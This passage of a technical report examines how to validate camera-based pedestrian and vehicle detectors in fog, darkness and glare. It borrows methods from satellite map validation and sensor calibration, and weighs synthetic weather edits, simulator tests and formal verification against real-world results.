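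*How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert, 2019) puts the typical accuracy of image interpretation at 80%, with individual interpreters ranging from 11% to 100%. It distinguishes lapses of vigilance during monotonous work, systematic misreadings, and estimation errors, which occur when a unit contains several classes and the interpreter gets their proportions wrong. Training and extra interpreters help with lapses and misreadings. For estimation errors, the paper proposes labelling points within a unit until the confidence interval is narrow enough, instead of labelling a fixed number in every unit. In simulations on a land-cover map of Wallonia, in Belgium, this reduced the work by 50% to 75%, with the largest reductions in uniform landscapes. A test team could apply the same idea by giving a clear daytime frame to one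 labeller and adding labellers to a foggy frame until they agree.

Agreement between labellers is weak evidence that a label is correct when visibility is poor. If three labellers each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, a majority vote misses only 2.8%, but if fog hides the same 10% from all three, the vote still misses 10%. In that case, better data would help more than additional labellers.

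### Better than the model, independent of it and blind to it

The protocol's rules for reference data address these problems. Reference labels should be of higher quality than the map, either because they come from better data, such as sharper images, or because people made them more carefully. They should be separate from the training data, and preferably made by people who didn't make the map. The labellers should not know what the map shows at the places they label. Tyukavina and colleagues rate a validation's independence with stars. A producer who checks a map against a held-back part of the training data gets one star. Three stars require separate reference data, blind labellers and validation by an outside organisation.

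For pedestrians, the better data could come from a thermal camera or a laser scanner that records the same scene. A cheaper source is video from the same camera a few seconds later. Someone who is invisible at 60 metres may be obvious at 15, and labellers can then trace that person back through the earlier frames. This doesn't work for people who leave the road before the car gets close, so testers should record how they established each label.

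Developers often save money by showing labellers the detector's own boxes and asking them to correct the mistakes, which breaks the blindness rule. A labeller who sees a dark frame with no boxes may move on without searching it. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind of dependence, which used maps with accuracies between 80% and 93% and sets of reference labels that each shared half their errors with one of the maps. With every set, the map that shared its errors ranked as the most accurate, even though true accuracy differed by up to 13 points. A developer who compares a new detector with an old one should expect a bias towards the old one if it helped to draw the labels.

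### Validation stages and local use

CEOS grades the validation of satellite products in four stages. The last column of this table suggests rough equivalents for a pedestrian detector.

| Stage | What a land-cover map needs | Equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparison with a small set of reference data, not necessarily drawn by chance | A score on whatever labelled images the team owns |
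| 2 | A probability sample of more than 30 places, with published methods and results | A random sample of encounters, with a published method |
| 3 | The same, but following agreed good practice, with standard errors for the accuracy figures | A miss rate and upper bound for every stratum, from labels that meet the rules above |
| 4 | An updated validation whenever the map changes | A new test after each change of software or camera |

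Tyukavina and colleagues recommend stage 3 for new global maps. Stage 4 is still uncommon, partly because map-makers lack funding for repeated validation. Detector developers may update their software many times a year, so stage 4 is both more important for them and harder to reach.

Because a map with a good global accuracy score can still be inaccurate in some regions, Tyukavina and colleagues encourage anyone using a global map locally to assess its accuracy there themselves. For example, they advise caution with Dynamic World, a near-real-time global map, because its accuracy is low in mixed landscapes. A taxi company in a foggy port has a similar reason to test a detector on its own streets, even if the developer's overall test gave excellent results.

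### How satellite operators calibrate a sensor

Radiometric calibration establishes how a sensor's numbers relate to the light that reached it. For a sensor with a linear response,

L = (D − D₀) / g,

where L is the radiance (the brightness of the scene in physical units), D is the recorded number, D₀ is the number recorded in darkness and g is the sensor's responsivity. Suppose a sensor records 100 in darkness and 2,100 when the radiance is 50 units, so that g is 40. A year later it records 2,000 for the same light. Its responsivity has fallen by 5%, and anyone who still uses the old value will think the scene is 5% darker than it is.

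Operators of satellites guard against this in several steps:

1. Before launch, engineers illuminate the instrument with light of known brightness and record its response.
2. After launch, they watch for drift, since vibration, radiation and deposits on the optics can all change the response.
3. They compare the satellite's measurements with those of instruments on the ground at a stable site, often in a desert. This is vicarious calibration.
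4. They correct the responsivity and state how uncertain the corrected value is.

The light in the first step has to be measured in shared units. A measurement is traceable to the international system of units (SI) if an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to those units. *Uncertainty budget for detector-based absolute radiometric calibration with GLAMR*, by Wang, Barsi and colleagues, describes such a chain for a laser system at NASA. It starts at NIST, the US standards institute, with a device that measures optical power to an uncertainty of 0.01% by matching the heat from absorbed light to the heat from an electric current. NIST uses this device to calibrate reference detectors, and uses those to calibrate NASA's portable radiometers. NASA points the radiometers at a white-coated hollow sphere that spreads laser light evenly, to calibrate monitors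 in the sphere. The satellite instrument then replaces the radiometers in front of the sphere. The lasers step through the wavelengths, and at each one a shutter opens and closes so that engineers can subtract the dark signal.

Every link adds some uncertainty, and an uncertainty budget lists the contributions. For wavelengths from 400 to 950 nanometres, which include most visible light, Wang and colleagues give these figures, each at one standard uncertainty:

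| Source of uncertainty | Size |
|---|---|
| Calibration of the portable radiometers by NIST | 0.15% |
| Unevenness of the light from the sphere | 0.10% |
| Gaps between the wavelengths tested | 0.05% |
| Repeatability of the whole system | 0.04% |
| Variation in the laser's wavelength | 0.04% |
| Variation in the laser's brightness | 0.02% |
| Non-linear response of the monitors | 0.02% |
| Choice of data-processing method | 0.02% |
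| Combined | 0.20% |

The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, which assumes that the errors are independent. Squaring makes the largest items dominate, so removing the six smallest would only reduce the total to 0.18%. The traditional method, which uses a calibrated lamp, has an uncertainty of 2% or more. GLAMR's uncertainty is higher at infrared wavelengths that water vapour absorbs, where changing humidity in the sphere raises the total to as much as 1.26%.

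A budget covers only the errors somebody thought to include. In April 2023, a NASA team checking the sphere before a calibration found laser light in it at an unwanted wavelength. The team added filters and now enters zero for this error, which is reasonable only while it keeps checking. The budget is also valid only if there is no significant stray light. When Wang and colleagues wrote the paper, NASA had used GLAMR mostly to measure how an instrument's response varies with wavelength, and had tested GLAMR's absolute accuracy on only one demonstration instrument. They planned to look for missing errors by comparing GLAMR's results with those of the traditional method for several instruments, including one on Landsat 9.

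### Checking for drift against the desert

For comparisons after launch, many operators use a shared network of ground stations. CEOS's *Radiometric Calibration Network (RadCalNet)* describes five sites: a dry lakebed in Nevada, a desert plain in Namibia, a stony plain in the south of France, and two sites at Baotou in China, one natural and one artificial. Since 2018 they have supplied SI-traceable reflectance values every 30 minutes, and the service has more than 1,000 registered users. An operator can combine comparisons from Nevada and Namibia because they use common units. Two test tracks with calibrated light meters could pool their results in the same way.

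Abstracts from JACIE (2026), a series of US meetings on satellite image quality, describe four more sites joining the network and a re-evaluation of its uncertainty figures. Users complain mainly about gaps and delays in the data. One project is working out how many comparisons an operator needs for a reliable check, which is not yet well established.

*Feasibility of satellite vicarious calibration using HYPERNETS surface reflectances* (2024) gives a rough idea of how accurate individual comparisons are, using a separate set of ground instruments and passing satellites. The researchers measured how much sunlight the surface reflected, used a model of the atmosphere to calculate what the satellite should record, and compared that with what it recorded within an hour of the ground measurement. At the Namibian site, the results agreed to within 5% for Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 and 9. At a snow-covered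 site in Antarctica, most comparisons differed by more than 10% because the low sun cast shadows across the uneven snow. A single comparison therefore can't reveal a drift of 2% or 3%, and a calibration site becomes unreliable when the sun is low.

### Measuring conditions instead of naming them

The same study shows how easy it is to mislabel a condition. During one of ten comparisons with Sentinel-2 in Namibia, there was low fog over the site. The fog dimmed the light too little for the automatic clear-sky check to detect it, and the researchers found it only in photographs from the instrument. They excluded that comparison, which was also an outlier. A team testing a detector should make such exclusions before it sees the detector's output. Otherwise, it may look for fog only when the result is bad.

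Errors in the log distort results most for rare strata. Model 1, the hypothetical detector from earlier, misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 40% in glare, and glare accounts for 0.5% of encounters. If the log wrongly records 1% of the daytime encounters as glare, nearly two-thirds of the cases recorded as glare will be ordinary daylight. The measured miss rate in glare then falls from 40% to 14%, although the detector has not changed.

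Words such as "night" and "fog" make these errors more likely, because two people can reasonably apply them differently. Measured quantities can replace most of them:

- Illuminance, in lux, is the light falling on a surface, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. Testers should measure it where the pedestrian stands, since a lit car park and a dark lane can be metres apart.
- Visibility, in metres, describes how quickly fog, rain or snow weakens the view.
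- The sun's height and its angle from the camera's axis follow from the time, the location and the direction of travel, so a team can calculate them for old recordings too. It still needs to know whether cloud covered the sun.
- Contrast at the sensor is the difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the background, divided by the brightness of the background. It is closest to what the detector has to work with.

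In uniform daytime fog, contrast falls with distance roughly as

C = C₀ × 0.05^(d/V),

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 300 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 61% of the original contrast. With a visibility of 100 metres, only 22% is left. A log would call both "fog". The formula doesn't hold at night, when fog also scatters the car's own headlamps back into the lens.

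These measurements need uncertainty budgets too, though much simpler ones than NASA's. Suppose a light meter is accurate to 3%, the light varies by 10% around the spot where the pedestrian stands, and it changes by 5% during the test. Combining these as before gives a total uncertainty of 11.6%. Measuring at several points would reduce this, but a more expensive meter would hardly help. If the claim is that the detector works down to 1 lux, the team needs a reading of about 0.84 lux or lower to be 95% sure that it tested at 1 lux or darker. At a reading of exactly 1 lux, the true level could easily have been 1.1.

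### Standards for car cameras

Until recently, the car industry had no consistent way to measure the image quality of its cameras. A working group of the engineering association IEEE, known as P2020, began to address this in 2016. Its standard for automotive image quality, IEEE 2020-2024, came out in March 2025 and sets out objective test methods, according to IEEE (2025). Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists what it measures; the company sells camera-testing tools and helped to write the standard. There are seven indicators:

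- flare, or stray light inside the camera
- geometric calibration, which the standard validates
- noise
- dynamic range, the span from the darkest to the brightest detail in one image
- spatial frequency response, a measure of sharpness
- flicker, which pulsed LED lamps can cause
- contrast performance

Flare, dynamic range and contrast are most relevant to low sun. Bright light scattered inside the lens can wash out a pedestrian near the sun's position even when the sensor works perfectly. But the standard tests the camera, not the detector that uses its images, so a good flare score does not show that the detector has a low miss rate in glare. IEEE has a follow-on project that also covers how installation in a vehicle and its changing behaviour affect image quality. That seems necessary because a windscreen can also scatter light.

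A developer could use these measurements much as satellite operators use theirs, measuring the cameras before the first test and then checking them regularly against grey and white panels at the depot, under lamps of measured brightness. If a camera's responsivity or sharpness had changed by more than a set amount, the developer would investigate before using any more of its recordings. Depot panels won't reveal some faults, such as scratches that scatter light only in low sun.

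### How changes in the camera affect detection

How large a change in light matters depends on the detector. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) treats the light in a scene and the camera's own light settings as separate sources of error. A longer shutter time, a higher ISO setting and a wider aperture all brighten the image, but the first blurs movement, the second can add noise, and the third keeps less of the scene in focus. Two equally bright images can therefore differ in blur, noise and focus. To separate these effects, *SNAP* (2025) uses 37,558 photographs taken under controlled lighting with one model of camera, covering the available combinations of the three settings in steps of one stop, a factor of two in light. Most cameras choose their settings automatically, so a test log should record them along with the scene's light level in lux.

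Detection may barely change until the camera gets much worse, and then fail. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) found that precision depended only weakly on noise up to a critical threshold. If that is typical, good results at one light level are weak evidence of good results at a slightly darker one. The paper also compared four aperture shapes. At the standard sensitivity, none of the six pairwise differences was statistically significant, but the comparisons had at most eight degrees of freedom and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

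*RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on three sets of raw images, the sensor's output before the camera turns it into an ordinary picture, then shifted the colour of the light, the exposure and the number of brightness levels. Accuracy fell sharply in each case once the images departed from the training conditions. A commercial system may cope better, because these detectors had a deliberately simple input stage and the researchers used the result to motivate their own method.

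They also compared detection on processed and unprocessed images. On a low-light version of one dataset, standard image processing raised one type of detector's score (mAP) from 0.55 to 0.86, but at normal exposure it raised the score only from 0.87 to 0.90. Processing can also do harm. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that noise removal can erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. An update to a camera's processing software could therefore improve detection at night and worsen it in glare, even if the detector is unchanged.

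Dirt and water on the lens can affect detection as much as the weather. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a test of a device that blows raindrops off a camera lens. In the rain, the average pedestrian detection rate was 8.3% without the device and 41.6% with it. The experiment was small, with 100 seconds of recording in each condition, and the rain may have changed between recordings, but the difference is large enough to justify separate strata for wet and clean lenses.

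### Where the satellite comparison breaks down

The relation between light and a satellite instrument's readings is stable, so a calibration carries over from one day to the next. Raw values from a car's sensor are also linear over most of their range, but automatic exposure and image processing change the relation from scene to scene. A tester who has only the finished video usually can't work out how much light reached the lens. Saving some raw images with their exposure settings solves most of this problem, but it can't recover the brightness of areas where the sensor reached its maximum.

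Calibration also serves different purposes in the two fields. Climate scientists use the radiance itself, and detecting slow changes in the climate requires an uncertainty of about 0.15%. A 20% change in brightness may not affect a pedestrian detector. The tolerance for a car camera should come from experiments that vary the brightness, sharpness or colour of the images until the miss rate rises, and it will probably be far looser than NASA's. Even perfect calibration of the camera would not show that the detector finds pedestrians reliably.

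Labels are harder to check for road scenes than for satellite images. A forest usually remains long enough for someone to visit it or find a sharper image, but a pedestrian leaves the scene within seconds. Any better source of reference data, such as a thermal camera, must therefore record during the drive.

### Carrying results from one camera to another

The evidence on swapping sensors is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe existing raw-image detectors as brittle when the sensor changes. *UniISP* (2026) reports a milder effect from tests of image-processing software on low-light raw images from two brands. With software trained only on Sony images, a detector scored 32.1 on Nikon images, which was 2.1 points below a detector trained on raw Nikon images. Software trained on Nikon images gave the best score. *UniISP* describes this as reasonable transfer, and for many uses it is. But for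 a safety claim, the loss in each condition matters more than the loss in the average score.

It seems reasonable to carry a result over if both cameras have the same sensor design, lens, exposure control and processing software, and if measurements show that they differ by less than the detector is known to tolerate. A different sensor or new processing software calls for a new test, but the team can make that test much more efficient by mounting both cameras on the same car. Each encounter then gives a direct comparison. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters in glare, 15 pedestrians escape detection with both cameras, 5 with the old one only and 11 with the new one only. The miss rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. The standard error of the difference is

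√(11 + 5 − (11 − 5)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.4 percentage points,

compared with 0.67 points if each camera had recorded its own 1,000 encounters. The calculation again assumes independent encounters. A 95% upper bound on the increase is about 1.3 points, so if the requirement leaves less room than that, the team needs more encounters before it can switch cameras.

Cameras of the same design vary, but calibrating one with lasers takes days, so a car maker can't do it for every unit. It can instead measure a random sample from the production line. If all 59 cameras in a sample fall within the tolerance, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of that production run fall outside it. Across a million cars, 5% is still 50,000 cameras, so the maker would probably want a larger sample or a quick automatic check of every unit.

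## Experiments that change light and weather in images

Mounting two cameras on one car isolates the effect of the camera. The effects of light and weather are harder to isolate because a car can't film the same people at the same moment in both daylight and darkness, or in both fog and clear air. In Mahin and colleagues' night tests, for example, the streets and cameras changed along with the light.

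To isolate the effect of fog, an experimenter can add it by computer to a labelled clear image and run the same detector on both versions. The people, the street and the labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used this design for drone detection, pairing synthetic scenes in bad weather with identical clear ones. Rain lowered the detector's score moderately, while falling leaves barely lowered it. Across conditions, misses rose much more than false alarms.

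Editing images also provides test cases that are otherwise scarce. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that one widely used set of real foggy driving scenes has only 101 images, and that another set has 1,027 in total across fog, rain, snow and sand.

### From corrupted photographs to matched scenes

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C. It applies 19 types of corruption to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, which gives 95 test sets according to *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025). Each type has five strengths. The types fall into four categories, which *BIRD* (2025) lists as noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

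R = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where c(x) is the corrupted image, f(c(x)) is the model's answer and y is the right one.

Researchers usually give every corruption equal weight when they average results. As *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) points out, nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. Averaging also hides differences between corruption strengths. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast change, and the ranking of models could change from one level to the next.

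ImageNet-C doesn't use the depth of a scene, so it can't make fog thicken with distance. A later benchmark, 3D Common Corruptions, uses depth to make blur and lighting more plausible.

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, uses real weather instead of the artificial weather in edited images. It pairs each driving image in fog, rain, snow or darkness with a view of the same place in normal conditions. The two views come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic also differ, and the comparison isolates the effect of the conditions less well than comparing an image with its edited copy.

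### Where three detectors fall short

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind so far. It presents ALONSO, a method for finding the mixtures of weather and darkness in which a detector still meets a required score. The researchers edited all 7,481 labelled training images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, to vary five factors, each with nine levels from 0 to 1: fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground.

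The fog edit uses an estimate of each pixel's depth. At fog intensity s, a fraction exp(−0.06sd) of an object's light gets through d metres of fog. Visibility is therefore about 50 metres in full fog (s = 1) and 100 metres in half fog (s = 0.5).

Combining all five factors would give 9⁵ = 59,049 settings. Li and colleagues varied at most three factors at a time and never mixed rain with falling snow, which left 4,201 settings (1 with no factors, 40 with one, 576 with two and 3,584 with three). At each setting, they calculated one F1 score for vehicles over the whole image set. They required an F1 of 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached on the clear images.

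| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Settings that meet 0.65 (of 4,201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

At that mix of fog and darkness, YOLO11s, the best detector on clear images, was the only one below the requirement. This rarely happened. Faster R-CNN met the requirement when YOLO11s didn't at only 28 settings, and the reverse was true at 769. But a clear-weather score doesn't show how fast performance will fall. YOLO11s lost 0.139 at this mix, while RT-DETR-L lost only 0.032.

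An F1 of 0.65 would also be a lax safety requirement. A detector with no false alarms reaches it at a recall of 0.65 / 1.35 = 48%, so it could miss 52% of vehicles and still pass. A safety team could use the same method with a limit on the miss rate instead.

### Choosing about 69 tests out of 729

Three factors with nine levels each give 729 settings, and testing one setting means running the detector on thousands of images. ALONSO measures some settings and predicts the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar scores. For each untested setting, the model supplies a predicted score μ and a standard deviation s, which is larger where few measurements are nearby. The probability that the detector meets the requirement is then

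p = Φ( (μ − 0.65) / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure for three factors is:

1. Measure the score at the centre and corners of the grid and at two random settings, 11 in all.
2. Fit the model, calculate p for every untested setting, and add up p(1 − p). Each term is 0.25 when the outcome is a coin toss and close to 0 when it is nearly certain.
3. Shortlist the eight settings closest to the requirement, relative to their uncertainty, and the eight with the largest standard deviations.
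4. For each, calculate how much a measurement there should reduce the sum, including its effect on other settings.
5. Measure the best one and refit. Stop after three updates in a row in which at most 10% of the grid is ambiguous, meaning that the 90% interval for the score includes 0.65.

In one two-factor run, the eighth test was at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875. The predicted score there was 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so p was 0.54. Measuring there was expected to reduce the sum by 1.53, with only 0.25 of the reduction at that setting and 1.28 at other settings on the grid. The measured score was 0.643, just below the requirement.

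On three-factor grids that contained both passes and failures, ALONSO stopped after 69.3 tests on average. It needed so few because the score changes gradually and its exact value doesn't matter when it is far from the requirement. With one factor, where the whole grid has nine settings, the saving was much smaller.

In 188 of 190 runs, ALONSO misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. Random selection with the same stopping rule used an average of 112 tests, and only 44 runs were that accurate. Both of ALONSO's unsuccessful runs involved Faster R-CNN on grids with very few failures (six and thirteen), and each run missed one failure. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a method that assumes smoothness can overlook a narrow range of failing settings, such as one sun angle on a wet road.

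### Reusing the results for another detector or street

Li and colleagues tested whether one detector's results can be reused for another at 304 settings between the grid points, using a fixed pattern of measurements. Predictions from a detector's own measurements were wrong 0.95% of the time. The error rose to 34.50% when they substituted another detector's boundary.

Much of that increase probably reflects overall strength, since YOLO11s meets the requirement at six times as many settings as RT-DETR-L. To correct for this, the researchers fitted one shape to all three detectors and shifted it up or down for each. The error fell to 12.32%, and to 5.22% with three times as many measurements. Shifting the shape can't remove the remaining error, because the detectors also differ in how strongly they respond to fog compared with darkness. A new version of a detector therefore needs its own measurements,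 even if its average score has barely changed.

ALONSO's predictions transferred less well to new scenes. Given a clear image from a known drive, it retrieves similar images with known results. It correctly predicted pass or fail for 77.76% of weather settings without any test on the new image, and for 81.95% after four tests. After those four tests, it still predicted a pass for 16% of the settings that failed. Scores for single images are also noisy. In one image with four vehicles, detecting one vehicle instead of two lowers the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.40.

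The withheld images were chosen at random from known drives, so many closely resembled images already tested. When the researchers withheld a continuous stretch of road instead, copying the result of the most similar tested image was wrong 38.72% of the time, up from 24.12%. Copying the result of a random image from the same drive was hardly worse, at 42.53%. Li and colleagues do not establish whether the boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route.

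### A comparison with a different ranking

Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 100 images with seven weather and lighting edits. Faster R-CNN withstood the strongest edits on average. It first failed at an average of 71.9% of full strength, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s. In the ALONSO study, however, YOLO11s met the requirement at more settings than Faster R-CNN.

The two studies measure different things. Pettersen and Zhu count a failure when the detector's result differs from its result on the clear image, and they check only the object it recognises best. A detector can do well on that measure while missing many other vehicles. An absolute requirement covering all objects is more relevant to a safety claim. The studies also used different images and edits, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement comes from the measure.

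Some of the results reflect the edits more than the detectors. All four detectors kept working until an image was about 90% darkened, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses that other studies report on real night images. When snow was added, the detectors' confidence fell sharply at strengths below 2.5% and then recovered as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute such jumps to the editing software, and add that edit strengths need calibrating against real quantities, such as metres of visibility, before anyone can use them as operating limits.

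### Combined conditions in a simulator

A simulator can change the sun, the weather and the objects in a scene before it draws the image. In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST reported tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They had a virtual car approach a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five detectors on its camera images. To pass, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and stay at or above that level.

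The first set of tests used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, with the sign either fully visible or obstructed to one of three degrees, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including changes to the sign's colour, contrast and texture.

Fog and a low sun had the largest effects, and results were least stable when the two occurred together. The lowest sun position was ten degrees below the horizon, so part of this effect is simply darkness. Three of the published cases, all with the altered sign, help to separate the causes:

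| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 metres |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0.40 |
| Dusk, sun straight ahead | about 0.40 |
| 71% fog, sun ten degrees above the horizon | about 0.02 |

Dusk made no difference at that distance, but fog with a low sun removed almost all the remaining confidence. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, confidence at the stopping distance was near zero even on a clear day, and it reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. Cloud, rain, fog and darkness together delayed this by another metre or two. The effect of a combination therefore can't be calculated by adding a fixed penalty for each condition. These are selected examples, though, so they don't show how often conditions interact.

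The criterion is too lenient in rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although their formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt. They also made two drives in a real car, with a person partly hiding the sign. At 25 miles per hour, confidence was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, as in some of the simulations. The drives support the findings on obstruction but did not test those on fog.

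### What a mathematical proof adds

Testing a model at nine levels of fog doesn't show how it behaves at the levels in between. Formal verification can cover those levels too, by using the network's weights to calculate bounds on its output that hold for every input in a defined set. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses sets such as all versions of an image between 80% and 120% of its original brightness.

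Suppose a toy network takes a brightness b between 0.8 and 1.2 and outputs u − v, where u = 2b − 1 and v = b. Since u lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and v between 0.8 and 1.2, the calculated range for the output is −0.6 to 0.6. The true range is only −0.2 to 0.2, because u and v rise together. A range calculated this way always contains the true range but may be wider, so a "safe" verdict holds for every brightness in the set, while failure to reach that verdict may be a false alarm. Splitting the brightness range in half and treating each half separately narrows the calculated range to between −0.4 and 0.4.

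Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a more refined version to small networks that steer a simulated car. At points along two routes, they rendered the view in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or with a low sun. They defined the strengths in between by blending the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

They then bounded the average steering error along the route and compared it with the limit, the error that would take the car out of its lane. On the highway, every pass-or-fail result matched the outcome of driving the route in the simulator. On the second road, a network trained only on clear images would have passed a check in full-strength fog, where its average error was 0.69 times the limit, but at 41% strength the error was 1.01 times the limit. With a low sun, the error was 0.37 times the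 limit at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%.

The worst case can therefore lie between the tested conditions, which is the best argument for this kind of proof. But the driving results complicate that argument, because the car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated error was within the limit. A failure at 41% strength can't explain why the car left its lane at 100%. Perhaps averaging the error over the whole route hid a stretch where it was large.

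A proof also covers only the images it was run on, here the captured frames and their blends. An equal blend of clear and foggy images leaves distant objects far more visible than fog of half the density would. With the ALONSO fog formula, full fog lets through 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away and 0.2% from one at 100 metres. Fog of half the density lets through 22% and 5%, while the blend keeps 52% and 50%. The study's "low sun" also left the second road in shadow, so its results don't cover glare.

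The method is also limited to small networks and images. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible for a network that recognises runways. In an ordinary driving image, a nearby pedestrian is far more than 32 pixels tall.

### Is rendered weather close enough to real weather?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the weather isn't real. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) splits this objection into two questions: whether the difference between artificial and real weather can be measured, and whether it changes the test's conclusion. The second is more important, because an image can look wrong to a person and still affect a detector as real weather would.

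The most direct evidence comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). It compares the scores of many models that label every pixel of a street scene on images altered with 15 ImageNet-C-style edits and on ACDC's real images.

| Synthetic edit | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
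| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall and that researchers needn't go out to capture such images, but this is too strong for a safety claim about each condition. Scores in synthetic fog have a correlation of 0.349 with scores in real fog, so they account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did, so an edit's name doesn't reliably show which real condition it represents. The weak result for night is less surprising, because none of the 15 edits was designed to imitate night.

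Even a perfect correlation would show only that models rank in the same order on synthetic and real images. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be 1.

Newer edits look much better than these. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge edited driving scenes. The models accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based software. For most conditions, the leading editors matched or beat the acceptance rate of real photographs, although night remained difficult. The researchers have not yet checked these judgements against human ones.

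However, images that look realistic don't necessarily have the right effect on a detector. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026), 22 people compared pairs of images, one with a new synthetic fog and one with an older version, and judged the new fog more realistic 92.95% of the time. But detectors pretrained on the new fog and then trained on real fog did no better on real fog than those pretrained on the older version (average scores of 0.272 and 0.279).

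Mohamed and Huang also tested detectors trained without images of real fog. The detector trained on clear images lost a noticeable part of its score in synthetic fog. In real fog it scored 0.065, while the two detectors trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. A team that relied on a synthetic test could therefore choose the wrong detector, although all three scores are so low that their order means little. The results in real fog show no benefit from training on synthetic fog.

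Ghalan and colleagues found that a standard fog formula reproduced the CARLA simulator's foggy images fairly well, yet their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, tunes its rain and snow so that selected image statistics fall within the range of real photographs. It acknowledges that this doesn't show that model rankings will carry over to real photographs.

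Matching results on real and synthetic images can also mislead. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real driving scenes with synthetic copies in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. To find the parts of each image that mattered most to a network's output, they searched for a small change in the pixels that would shift the output by a set amount. Across ten image generators and three networks, a similar appearance or output was at best a weak sign that the network relied on the same parts of both images. For example, if a network finds the road edge in synthetic fog from a texture that real fog would hide, its good result won't carry over to real fog.

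*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that results on generated images carry over to real ones. The researchers rebuilt 53 computer-generated scenes inside a real car, using a doll for a baby, and the system's results on the two versions agreed 89% of the time. But these were car interiors without any weather, and an 11% disagreement is large compared with a 1% miss rate.

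It seems best to check the edited images against whatever real images exist, separately for each condition. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 300 pedestrians in real fog. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 14%. If the miss rate is 4% on edited images with similar visibility and pedestrians at similar distances, the team shouldn't use those images to estimate the miss rate in fog.

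### Exposure shares and real failure rates

YOLO11s met the requirement at 72% of ALONSO's settings, but that is not the share of driving in which it works. About 85% of the settings combine three factors, which is surely not true of most journeys. Including more mild levels would have changed the percentage even with the same detector. Calculating an overall miss rate requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which has to come from driving and weather records.

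Editing also changes only what the software is designed to change. Real fog can wet the lens and scatter headlamp light, and the camera may adjust its exposure in response. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer people and vehicles are on the street in fog. An edited clear-weather scene keeps its original people and vehicles, so even with a perfect fog effect, the test would give the miss rate for a clear-weather mix of encounters.

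Results on real images are less favorable. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's confidence threshold using images from clear days, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. On real night images, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Separate thresholds for night brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

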